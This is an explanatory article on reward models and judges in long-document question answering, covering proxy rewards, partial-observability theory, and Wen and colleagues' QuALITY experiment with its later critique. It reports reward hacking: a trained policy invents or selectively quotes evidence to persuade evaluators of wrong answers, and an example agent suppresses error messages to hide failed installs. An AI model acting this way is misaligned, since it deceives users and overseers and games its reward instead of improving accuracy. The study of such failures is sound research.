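# What a reward model must see to reward correct answers in long-document question answering

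## What does a reward model do, and who sees the document in long-document question answering?

Long-document question answering means answering questions about a text thousands of words long, such as a short story or a magazine feature. Developers can train a language model for it by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, receives a numerical score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict which answers people would approve of. The model in training is called the policy, and the person or machine that scores its answers is called the judge.

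Whether an answer about a story is right depends on what the story says, so it matters whether the judge and the policy each have the story. In published experiments, the judge or the policy has sometimes not had it.

### From judgements to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, and the method became standard. It starts with a language model that can already follow instructions and adds three steps.

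First, a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 training prompts. Each ranking gives one comparison for every pair of responses, so ranking nine responses yields 36 comparisons.

Second, the developer trains a reward model on those comparisons. It takes in a prompt x and a response y and puts out a single number, r(x, y). The usual form, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in full, ties these numbers to choices:

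P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability of the choices people made. Since the formula uses only differences between scores, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a score of 3 from one reward model can't be compared with a score of 3 from another.

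The formula also takes only the prompt x and the response y as inputs, so a fact that appears in neither cannot change the score. This limit mattered little for InstructGPT, because the reward model received the same prompt as the policy. If a user pasted an article into the prompt, both models received it. With long documents, the two models can receive different text if a developer leaves the document out of the reward model's input or shortens it for only one of them.

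Third, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm updates the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes outputs that scored better than expected more likely and those that scored worse less likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) defines an objective that offers no further gain once an output's probability has moved a small fraction from its old value, which keeps each update small.

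No person reads anything during this third step, so the policy can drift towards outputs that the reward model scores highly but people would not. To guard against this, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score, β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), where π is the current policy, π₀ is the model it started from and β sets the penalty's strength. The further the policy moves from π₀, the higher the reward model's score must be to offset the penalty.

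A developer can also prompt an existing language model to act as judge instead of using a trained reward model. The prompt contains instructions, the question and the outputs to compare, and the judge's verdicts serve as the training signal. This costs less than collecting human preferences, although Lambert reports that such judges tend to trail trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks. He reprints a well-known judging prompt written for the chat benchmark MT-Bench. Its instructions are to compare two answers impartially on accuracy, relevance, depth and several other qualities, and not to favour the longer one. The template has room only for a user's question and the two answers, so the judge is given nothing to check accuracy against. That may be enough for general chat, where the judge can draw on what it already knows, but not for questions about a story it has never read.

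### Correctness, approval and proxy reward

One question in the dataset described below is "What is Russell's greatest fear?", and the correct answer is being lost and alone. A policy might answer "losing his mind" and support this with a fluent paragraph about Russell's state of mind. There are then three separate things to measure.

The first measure is correctness, which the answer fails. Averaged over a dataset, correctness gives ground-truth accuracy, the share of answers that match the dataset's correct answer. The second is human approval, and an evaluator with only a few minutes may well find the answer convincing and accept it. The third is the proxy reward, the score that the policy trains on. A reward model that has learned from such evaluators may also score the answer highly.

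Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, write correctness, human approval and the proxy reward as R\*, R^human and R^train. In their account, judgments of correctness usually come from several experts working without a time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. Approval comes from individual people under time pressure. The proxy is a cheap automatic stand-in for that approval and inherits its weaknesses. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy reward without making the policy better at the intended task.

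Even before a language model is trained against a reward model, the reward model's scores can differ from contractors' preferences, and those preferences can differ from what users want. Ouyang and colleagues found that two of their contractors agreed on which response was better only about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data about 70% of the time. The contractors also hadn't written most of the prompts, so they could misjudge what the user wanted.

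On a programming task, Wen and colleagues found that a crude proxy matched human verdicts more closely than full correctness did. The proxy was whether a program passed the two simplest of its unit tests. It correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as different people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). Full correctness, meaning that the program passed every test, correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49.

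If a dataset has an answer key, a developer can reward the policy for matching the key rather than for gaining approval. Lambert treats this as a separate method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Most questions people ask about their own documents have no key, so the other two quantities matter.

### The QuALITY dataset

Much of the evidence on judges and long documents comes from one dataset, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions on 381 English texts, most of them science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg and the rest magazine articles and other non-fiction. The texts average 5,159 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the longest has 7,759. Writers read a whole text before writing questions on it, each with four answer options.

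Two groups of readers then tested every question. In the first group, three or five people read the passage with no time limit and answered. Their majority vote set the correct answer, and the researchers threw out any question that most of them found ambiguous or unanswerable. In the second group, five people had the passage on screen for 40 seconds, long enough to skim or search for a phrase, and then had 5 seconds to choose an answer. If most of the second group chose a wrong answer, the question went into the hard subset, which contains 49.9% of all questions.

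To measure human performance, Pang and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to new readers without a time limit. Their majority vote matched the answer key on 93.5% of the sampled questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. The key is therefore good but open to dispute, so small differences between high scores deserve little weight.

The untimed readers also estimated how much of the passage a person would need in order to answer. On hard questions, 81% of the ratings were for at least a long paragraph or two, and 26% were for at least a third of the passage. Readers agreed poorly with each other on this, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that the deciding evidence, the part of the source text that settles which answer is correct, seldom fits into a single sentence. Word-matching does not find this evidence, because choosing the option that shares the most words with the passage gives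 26.6% accuracy, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The options do give some clues to the answer, since the best model that Pang and colleagues trained on questions and options alone reached 43.3%.

Experiments on judges commonly cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the best distractor (the wrong option that untimed readers found most tempting). Guessing then yields 50%, and accuracies from the two versions are not comparable. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also kept only hard questions about the science-fiction stories, and only those that every untimed reader had answered correctly. This removes most of the doubt about the answer key. The remaining texts are also longer, with a median of about 7,000 tokens.

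### Tokens, context windows and truncation

A language model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. In QuALITY's English prose, a token is roughly three quarters of a word. Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has a window of 4,096 tokens, which is too small for the average QuALITY passage even without the question and answer. Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has a window of 128,000 tokens, and the same passage fills about 4% of it.

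When a text is too long for a model, the simplest remedy is truncation, which keeps a fixed number of tokens from the start and drops the rest. Pang and colleagues had to do this with some of their models in 2021. For others, they kept only the sentences that best matched the question, up to 300 words. Either method may remove the evidence that decides the answer, and even a more capable model could not then recover it.

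The input limit set for training can be much lower than the model's context window. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that a setting in the code behind Wen and colleagues' disputed QuALITY experiment cut the story to fit within 482 tokens. That is less than an eighth of what Llama 2 could hold and less than a tenth of an average passage. Developers have a reason to set such limits because long inputs make training expensive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with whole stories, each run occupied eight A100 graphics processors for about three days. With current models, truncation therefore depends mostly on cost and configuration. It is easy to overlook because training finishes even when text is missing.

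### Who sees what

The table sets out what can reach each party when a policy answers a question about a document and argues for its answer.

| | Question | Options | Answer | Argument | Quotes | Source text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | yes | yes | writes it | writes it | selects or invents them | none, part or all |
| **Reward model** | yes | yes | yes | yes | in some designs | none, part or all |
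| **Human evaluator** | yes | yes | yes | yes | in some designs | none or all, often with a time limit |
| **Answer key** | yes | yes | yes | no | no | all, through the readers who set it |

The first four columns hardly vary between experiments, so the designs differ mostly in the last two. A quotation in an argument is evidence only if it is genuine, so in some designs a program checks each quotation word for word against the source text. One that matches is called a verified quote. The answer key is a list of correct options. A program compares the policy's choice with this list and ignores the argument. The list reflects the document only because people read the whole document.

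"All" in the last column can also be misleading, because people who have the whole document may not have time to read it carefully. QuALITY's hurried readers had the whole passage on their screens, but on half of the questions, most of them still chose a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues also gave their hired evaluators the whole passage, with three minutes per question.

An information asymmetry exists when one party has more of the source text than another. Either the judge or the models being judged can have more. Khan and colleagues gave the story to the models that argued but not to the judge, to test whether debate (two models arguing for opposite answers) would help the judge choose. Wen and colleagues used evaluators who could open the complete story and a policy that had trained on truncated stories. If neither side has the text, there is no asymmetry, but neither side can tell which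 answer is right.

A gap in access to the text is different from a gap in ability. In some of the debates that Khan and colleagues ran, GPT-4-Turbo was both debater and judge, so debater and judge had equal skill and differed only in what they had read. Giving the judge the story would have closed that gap, but it would not help a judge who could not follow the story. Khan and colleagues withheld the text to simulate a future in which models know more than the people who supervise them, and they acknowledged that a future model could surpass its supervisors in ways other than what it has read. The simulation is closest when the judge lacks a fact that a quotation can supply. It is weaker when the judge would have to follow reasoning beyond its ability, because a judge can have every relevant passage and still fail to follow the argument.

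## Why can a judge without the document not reward correct answers?

If a judge's input contains neither the document nor an argument with evidence from it, the judge must score an answer the same way whether the document supports or contradicts it. Training on such scores can still change a policy a great deal, but very little of that change will make its answers more correct.

### The best score a judge can give

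Let C equal 1 if the policy's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let w stand for everything in the judge's input. Suppose the judge should keep the squared difference between its score and C as small as possible on average. The best score is then

r(w) = P(C = 1 | w)

which is the probability that the answer is right, given w. A more capable judge may calculate this probability more accurately, but no judge can improve on it, because w holds no further information about C.

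For a judge without the document, w consists of the question and options q, the answer a and the argument m. A policy that hasn't seen the deciding evidence writes a and m from q, from its earlier training and from random sampling. Take the question about Russell's greatest fear, and imagine a second version of the story in which he really does fear losing his mind. A policy that has read neither version will write the same paragraphs with the same probabilities in both cases. A paragraph from this policy therefore gives the judge no reason to favour one version over the other, and

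P(C = 1 | q, a, m) = P(C = 1 | q, a)

A judge without the document should give every argument for the same answer the same score, though it may score different answers differently because the wording of the options gives some clues.

The equation fails if the policy saw the story in pretraining. QuALITY's science-fiction stories are publicly available, so a policy may remember one and argue from memory, in which case it counts as having seen the evidence. A policy that reasons better than the judge can point out clues in the question that the judge missed, but this only brings the judge's estimate closer to P(C = 1 | q, a).

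Real reward models give different scores to different arguments for the same answer. One might give 0.65 to a confident argument and 0.55 to a hesitant one. By the equation above, this difference is unrelated to correctness, so it can only reward style. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the effect, though often not by much. At the optimum of reward minus penalty, a reward difference of Δ multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring output over the other by exp(Δ/β). With β at 0.05, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a confident argument over a hesitant one by about seven.

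Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that language models judging school mathematics without a reference answer also scored answers on plausibility, although they could have worked out the correct answers themselves. Zhou proves that if a judge independently commits to its own answer first, its false-positive rate is no higher than its own error rate. But a judge that hasn't read the story can only guess at the answer, so the limit on its false-positive rate is the error rate of guessing.

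### How rewards change accuracy

Lambert derives the standard update, which weights each output by its score minus a baseline. Subtracting the baseline, often the average score, makes the updates less noisy. If all outputs score the same, the average update is zero.

The effect on accuracy is easiest to see in a simpler training method. The developer samples many answers, keeps those that the judge accepts and trains the policy to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses this method. An output's new probability is its old probability times its acceptance rate r, divided by the overall acceptance rate E[r]. Averaging C over the new probabilities gives

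new accuracy = old accuracy + Cov(r, C) / E[r]

The covariance, Cov(r, C), is positive when right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones and zero when scores and correctness are unrelated. If c is the old accuracy, the covariance equals c(1 − c) times the judge's discrimination, which is its acceptance rate on right answers minus its acceptance rate on wrong ones. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right. A judge that accepts 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones raises accuracy to 57% in one round. A judge that accepts 70% of both leaves accuracy at 50%, no matter how much the policy's style changes.

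Imitating successful actions improves a policy little when the actions succeed at nearly the same rate, even if every success is identified correctly. In Russo's example, a policy picks equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round of imitating successes raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Russo shows that with a proxy reward, the gain also scales with the correlation between the proxy's advantages and the true advantages. An action's advantage is its expected reward minus the average.

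Policy-gradient methods such as PPO give less weight to outputs that the policy rarely writes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the simplest setting, the push on an output equals its advantage times its current probability. A judge's mistakes about outputs that the policy almost never writes therefore have a negligible effect at first. The longer the training, the rarer an output must be at the start for the paper's guarantee of a negligible effect to hold. A judge that tends to reward invented quotations might do no harm to a policy that seldom invents any, but quickly harm one that often does.

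If a judge's scores are the true probabilities r(w), the covariance equals the variance of the scores. A well-calibrated judge without the document gives nearly the same score to every answer, so the policy learns slowly from it. This fits the experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), where the variance of rewards under the starting policy strongly predicted how fast both the proxy reward and the true reward rose. For the true reward, the best predictor was variance combined with the reward model's accuracy. A judge that strongly prefers certain styles gives widely varying scores and can change the policy quickly, but the policy's answers may not become more accurate.

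A rising acceptance rate is no sign that accuracy is improving. Zhou writes the rate as

acceptance rate = c × (acceptance of right answers) + (1 − c) × (acceptance of wrong answers)

so training can raise it through the last term alone. With c fixed at one half, a policy that learns to win acceptance for 90% of its answers, right or wrong, instead of 60%, raises the acceptance rate by 30 points without answering one more question correctly. Discrimination measured before training may not last either. In one of Zhou's mathematics experiments, the judge's discrimination fell from 0.31 to 0.06 as the policy trained against it.

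Researchers have begun extending this analysis beyond correctness. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Inventing quotations would be one such trait.

### The four combinations of access

A simplified example shows what access to the text changes. Each question has two options, one of which looks more plausible from the question alone. The more plausible option is right 60% of the time. The policy starts by choosing it half the time, so the policy's initial accuracy is 50%. Anyone with the text can tell which answer is right, and the judge scores answers as accurately as its input allows.

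If only the policy has the document, the result depends on whether the judge can check any of the policy's argument, so this case has two rows. In the first, the judge can check nothing, and the policy can argue equally convincingly for either answer. In the second, a verified quote settles half of the questions, and no genuine quote supports a wrong answer.

| Who has the text | Average score, right answers | Average score, wrong answers | Covariance | Usable covariance | Accuracy that maximizes reward |
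|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 60% |
| **Policy only, nothing to check** | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 60% |
| **Policy only, verified quotes** | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 80% |
| **Judge only** | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 60% |
| **Both** | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100% |

When neither the judge nor the policy has the document, the judge's best scores are 0.6 for the plausible option and 0.4 for the other. The policy gets the most reward by always choosing the plausible option, which is correct 60% of the time.

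When only the judge has the text, the plain covariance is as high as it can be, yet accuracy still stops at 60%. The policy uses the same parameters for every question. If two questions look alike to it and the plausible option is right in only one, the judge rewards that option there and penalizes it in the other, and the two updates largely cancel. The usable covariance measures what remains after this cancellation. It is the covariance of reward and correctness after both are averaged over all the documents that fit what the policy has seen. For a policy without the text, the usable covariance is 0.01 whether or not the judge has the text.

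When both the judge and the policy have the document, right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and the policy can distinguish them. This reward makes 100% accuracy possible but doesn't guarantee it, because rewarding only the final answer may do very little to help the policy learn to find the evidence.

### What one informed party can pass to the other

A policy that has read the document can pass evidence to the judge because its argument can depend on the text. P(C = 1 | q, a, m) may then differ from P(C = 1 | q, a), which is impossible if the policy has not read the document. But the argument helps the judge only if the policy could not easily have written an equally good one for the wrong answer. For example, the policy can easily make up a claim that Russell dreads solitude, but it can provide a verified quote in which he says so only if the story contains one.

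Verified quotes also change what the judge can infer from an argument without one. In the example, half of the right answers come with a deciding quote and score 1. The lack of a quote therefore makes an argument slightly less credible, and its score falls to 0.43 if it defends the plausible option and 0.25 if it defends the other. On questions that no quote can settle, the policy still scores highest by defending the plausible option. It ends up answering 20% of all questions wrong, although its own input contains the evidence against those answers. This is worse than ignorance, because the reward trains the policy to argue against the text on those questions.

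A judge that sees the story can pass little of what it knows to a policy that doesn't. The policy receives only a numerical score, after it has answered. From many such scores, it can learn which kinds of option tend to be right, but not what happens in the next story. If training repeats the same questions, the policy may memorize their answers, which will raise its accuracy in training but not on new stories.

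If the developer allows abstention, the judge can also teach the policy when to abstain, which may well be the most useful thing for a policy without the document to learn. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −2 and abstaining scores 0. A guess that is right 60% of the time averages 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the policy does better to abstain. It should guess only when its chance of being right exceeds two thirds.

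An informed judge has another benefit, although the table gives the same 60% with and without it. The policy may still guess, but if wrong answers score 0 however well it defends them, training no longer pushes it to make its guesses more persuasive.

### When a reward model learns from writers who had read the text

A developer might hope that a reward model could learn to recognize good arguments without the document. Wen and colleagues took roughly this approach with one of their reward models for QuALITY. They trained it on human judgements from Khan and colleagues' earlier debate experiments, in which people or GPT-4 wrote the arguments and the evaluators had no time limit. They then used it to score a different writer, a policy built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

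What an argument reveals about whether its answer is correct depends on who wrote it. Suppose that writers who have read the story include specific details, such as names and quoted phrases, in 80% of their arguments for right answers and 40% of those for wrong ones. If right and wrong answers are equally common, an argument with details is right two thirds of the time and one without details only a quarter of the time. A reward model that learns to score arguments accordingly would work well on new arguments by the same kind of writer, distinguishing right from wrong 70% of the time.

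Suppose the reward model now scores a policy that hasn't read the story and makes up details equally often for both answers. Details are now unrelated to correctness, but the reward model still gives 0.67 to an argument with details and 0.25 to one without. The policy learns to add details to every argument, so its average reward rises to 0.67 while its accuracy stays at 50%. Testing the reward model on held-out data would not have exposed the problem, because informed writers wrote those arguments too.

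Wen and colleagues had fine-tuned their starting policy to imitate human answers and arguments from an earlier debate study in which the debaters had the passage, so it could already write in the style of people who had read the text. Imitation can teach a model that good arguments contain names and quotations, but it can't supply the right names for a new story.

Fresh labels on the policy's own arguments, from evaluators who had the text, would teach the reward model that details in this policy's writing are not evidence of a correct answer. The policy would then have no incentive to invent them. But its accuracy would not improve beyond good guessing until it had the text as well. Fresh labels from evaluators without the text might still favor invented details, which may impress those evaluators too.

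### A theory of evaluators who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a general theory of RLHF with evaluators who observe only part of what a policy does. A policy's actions produce a sequence of states s with a true value G(s), called the return. The evaluator sees only the observations O(s). From these the evaluator forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which gives a probability to each sequence s′ that might have occurred, and estimates the return as

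G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible sequences s′. The evaluator then chooses between sequences according to the usual reward-model formula, with these estimates in place of the scores.

Standard RLHF treats these choices as if they reflected the true returns. If each state always produces the same observation, then even with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G. The policy then maximizes J_obs, the average of G_obs, when the developer wanted it to maximize J, the average of G.

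For a question about a document, the state would include the document and the policy's output, and the observation would be the output alone. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, G_obs is the probability the evaluator assigns to the answer being right. It plays the same role as r(w), except that the evaluator's beliefs may be mistaken.

Lang and colleagues define two errors. The overestimation error of a sequence is G_obs − G when that is positive and zero otherwise. The underestimation error is G − G_obs when that is positive and zero otherwise. They use these to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong, compared with a reference policy:

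- **Deceptive inflation:** the average overestimation error is higher, and so is J_obs. The policy looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more.
- **Overjustification:** the average underestimation error is lower, but so is J. The policy gives up real value to avoid being underrated.

They prove that a policy that maximizes J_obs but is not truly optimal must show at least one of these failures relative to a truly optimal policy that doesn't maximize J_obs. For any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals J_obs − J. The trained policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the optimal policy, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. Its average overestimation must therefore be higher, its average underestimation lower, or both.

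Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that has installed a graphics driver and may go on to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The return is 1 if the agent stops after the driver, 11 if it installs CUDA successfully, and −4 if the CUDA installation fails. The agent can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages, which gives a return of, say, −5. The evaluator reads only the log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure. An evaluator who thinks these equally likely values this log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

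Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. An attempt with normal logging is worth 3.5 on average, and the evaluator values it correctly. An attempt with errors suppressed is worth 3, but the evaluator values it at 4.5, so RLHF teaches the agent to hide its errors. With these numbers, RLHF stops favoring hiding only if the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above five sixths.

Overjustification can occur when the evaluator is too suspicious. In the second example, an agent has installed Python and may add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Compared with stopping, success is worth 5 and failure −1, and the installation again succeeds half the time. By default, a successful installation leaves no message. The agent can switch on detailed logging to prove its success, but the evaluator dislikes long logs, so a success is then worth, say, 4 instead of 5. The best policy is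 to install quietly, for an average of 2. If the evaluator thinks there is only a 10% chance that a silent log means success, quiet installation looks worth −0.25 and detailed logging looks worth 1.5, its true value. RLHF then selects detailed logging. An evaluator who puts that chance at 90% has the opposite problem, because the agent can skip the installation and still appear to have earned 4.5.

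In document question answering, a policy could inflate its apparent accuracy by backing a wrong answer with an invented quotation. It could also overjustify a right answer by padding it with long quotations when the user wanted one sentence.

### When the true reward can be recovered

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF ignores the evaluator's limited view. Lang and colleagues therefore ask what a developer could learn by modelling the evaluator's beliefs exactly. If two return functions have the same average under those beliefs for every possible observation, apart from a constant, they produce the same choices, and the feedback can't distinguish between them. The set of differences that the feedback leaves open is called the ambiguity, written ker B ∩ im Γ. It contains the changes to the return that average to zero under the beliefs B and that some reward function on states could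 produce. If zero is the only such change, the choices determine the true return up to a constant.

The true return can be recovered in the NumPy example but not in the CUDA example, where a successful installation produces the same log with or without error suppression. The feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success, so a learner could wrongly give suppressed success a very high value and keep hiding errors. Lang and colleagues tested four settings of the two examples with simulated evaluators. Standard RLHF found the best policy in none of them, while training that modelled the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. They attributed one of those three results to luck, because their theory predicted that ambiguity remained in that setting.

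For long documents, recovering the return function would still not be enough, because the function takes the full state as its input, and the state includes the story. A developer already wants right answers to score 1 and wrong ones 0. To apply that rule to a particular answer, the reward model needs either an answer key or the evidence that settles the question.

J_obs and J are equal in the special case where the evaluator knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about the environment, even if it observes nothing. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. An evaluator who knew that a policy was right 60% of the time could score each answer 0.6, and the average would be correct. These scores would be enough to rank policies, but they would not show which answers deserved reinforcement, and the evaluator would need a new figure after every policy update.

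Their main results also rest on the strong assumptions that the evaluator forms beliefs over complete sequences of states and calculates averages from them, which people don't do in complex settings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the theory by describing evaluators' beliefs in terms of features of the outcome. It also studies when a developer can use a broader model that covers the evaluator's beliefs instead of specifying them exactly. Lang and colleagues also leave out cases in which the policy tells the evaluator what happened, such as an AI system that manages someone's savings and reports that they are growing. The argument in document question answering is also a report of this kind.

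The theory also assumes that the policy sees the full state, so it doesn't cover cases where the policy lacks the document. Lang and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues as evidence of behaviour consistent with deceptive inflation. But in the disputed QuALITY experiment, the policy saw only truncated stories during training, which also limited the accuracy it could reach. That policy doesn't meet the theory's assumption, so the theorem can't explain what it learned.

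## What happened when neither the reward model nor the policy could see the story?

Wen and colleagues' paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, asks whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to persuade people of wrong answers. It was not designed to study missing text. They named the effect "U-Sophistry", with the U short for "unintended". In earlier studies of misleading models, researchers had deliberately steered the model towards deception through prompts, training data or rewards. Wen and colleagues wanted to show that normal training can also produce a misleading model.

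In an earlier study on QuALITY, RLHF made a policy's answers more convincing but no more accurate. The policy had trained on truncated stories, and Chandna and colleagues later found that the reward models had received no story at all.

### The policy and its two reward models

The policy had to choose between two options and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 531 human answers and arguments, then trained it with PPO, once against each of two reward models.

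The task-specific reward model was trained on data from Khan and colleagues' debate experiments. Each of the 8,525 training examples contained a question, its options, an answer, an argument and an evaluator's verdict.

The general reward model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, read replies from two models and choose the better one. Those choices reflect what people like in a chat reply, but they include no judgments of whether an argument about a QuALITY story is right.

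### Three minutes with the passage

To measure human approval, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelancing site Upwork and gave each ten practice arguments. They dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and kept 35. Most of the 35 were teachers, writers, editors or college students.

For each item, an evaluator saw the question, the options, the policy's answer and argument, and the whole passage, and had three minutes to decide. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. They rated their confidence in the policy's answer on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and only a rating above 50% counted as approval, so "not sure" counted as a rejection. They did not know whether an argument came from the starting policy or the trained one, and nobody judged the same question twice.

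The sample contained 250 questions. On 200 of them, the starting policy and the trained policy were both right or both wrong, in equal numbers. On the other 50, only one was right. Wen and colleagues reweighted the results to match the full set of questions. They calculated the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, only on questions that both policies got wrong, of which there should be about 100.

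### Approval rose and accuracy did not

Accuracy hardly moved with either reward model. With the general one it fell by 1.8 points, from about 52% to about 50%, which is what guessing would give. The human measures changed much more:

| | Task-specific reward model | General reward model |
|---|---|---|
| **Human approval** | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points |
| **Evaluators' error rate** | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
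| **False-positive rate** | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% |

Both columns start from the same policy, yet its false-positive rate is 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. The two comparisons use different sets of wrong answers, so a gap of a few points means little, but the increases of about 24 points are much larger. Wen and colleagues also checked that the result did not come from a few gullible evaluators. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model and for 76% with the general one, and a paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.003 in both cases. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both policies, so they had not stopped trying. They also accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence after the policy was trained.

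People who had both the passage and the argument were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin flip.

A rough estimate suggests that the extra approval went almost entirely to wrong answers. If half of the policy's answers are right, the change in acceptance of wrong answers equals the change in approval plus the change in the error rate, and the change in acceptance of right answers equals the change in approval minus the change in the error rate. On that assumption, acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 17 points with the general reward model, and acceptance of right answers rose by about 2. With the task-specific model, acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 22 points, while acceptance of right answers fell by about 10.

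On the same assumption, the evaluators' discrimination is 1 minus twice the error rate. During training, it fell from 0.18 to 0.04 with the general reward model and from 0.14 to −0.17 with the task-specific one. The evaluators could barely tell right answers from wrong ones even before training.

### Invented and selective evidence

The starting policy already made up quotations, probably because of its imitation training. Wen and colleagues found that training made the invented quotations more relevant. One question was how Martians differ from humans from Earth, and both policies chose the wrong answer, that Martians are much dirtier. The starting policy supported it with lines about drab dresses and a dislike of recreation, and an evaluator replied that some of the evidence was nonsense and some favoured the other option. The trained policy produced a line about being late for a bath and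 another about an apartment in disorder, and an evaluator found them convincing.

Other arguments used real text selectively. In one story, the Belphins rule the Earth, and the question is whether they are robots or an alien race. The correct answer is robots, but the trained policy argued for aliens and quoted the Belphins' own statement that they come "from beyond the stars". An evaluator accepted the argument and wrote that it provided the evidence needed. Finding the quotation in the passage would not have exposed the mistake.

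It can be hard to tell whether the evidence in an argument is genuine or fabricated. The paper's main example of fabrication is an argument about open-access publishing that cites economic studies and figures in billions of dollars. The evaluator who accepted it referred to the statistics as being in the article. QuALITY's sources include Peter Suber's book *Open Access*, so some of the quotation may well be genuine.

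Training also removed some obvious mistakes. The starting policy sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, or quoted a line that contradicted its own answer. It once argued that robots are neutral towards humans because their makers had programmed them to be "kind and helpful". The trained policy chose the same wrong answer but quoted only a description of machines that move predictably and obey. The trained policy's reasoning could still be faulty, but the faults were harder to notice. When asked how hybrid open-access journals differ from full ones, it gave a chain of "since" clauses whose last step did not follow, and an evaluator accepted the argument with 75% confidence.

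### A control trained on the answer key

Flat accuracy could also have come from a mistake in the training code. To check, Wen and colleagues trained a policy with the same method but rewarded it only for choosing the correct answer. They collected human verdicts on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, approval rose only slightly, and the false-positive rate rose much less than with the reward models.

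This control shows that the training method could improve accuracy when the reward depended on accuracy. The control probably used the same shortened stories. If so, the policy's input contained something useful, such as evidence in the opening or clues in the options, that the policy did not learn to use with either reward model. In that case, the policy's missing text alone can't explain the more persuasive wrong answers, because the control policy was missing just as much text but was not rewarded for arguing better.

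The false-positive rate was low partly because evaluators often chose "not sure", which counts as a rejection. They did so because the control policy's arguments stayed weak, as only the choice of answer affected the reward. The low rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that evaluators had become better at finding mistakes.

### One letter, and what the code contained

Chandna and colleagues first posted *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* in December 2025. They had planned to build on the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They began by running the original code with the general reward model. As in the original experiment, the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

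In each run, the trained policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting checkpoint that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time, which they had not known.

When Chandna and colleagues looked for the cause, they found two problems in the code:

- **The reward models never received the story.** The functions that request a score from either reward model pass on only the question, the options and the policy's output. The task-specific reward model had no story during its own training either.
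- **The policy received only the start of the story.** The 482-token limit cut off the rest.

The paper does not mention the cut. A table in its appendix omits the passage from the task-specific reward model's inputs. But the same table lists only the question and options as the policy's input, although the code also supplied the opening of the story, so a reader could easily take both entries for shorthand. Wen and colleagues have since defended the absence of the story from the reward models' inputs as part of the design.

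These two problems help explain why the policy favored a single letter. If a policy cannot tell which option is right, and each letter is right equally often, always answering "B" is as accurate as guessing at random. A reward model that cannot see the story cannot correct this habit. If nearly every output for a question chooses "B", the scores can only separate one argument for "B" from another, so almost all of the training goes into how the policy argues.

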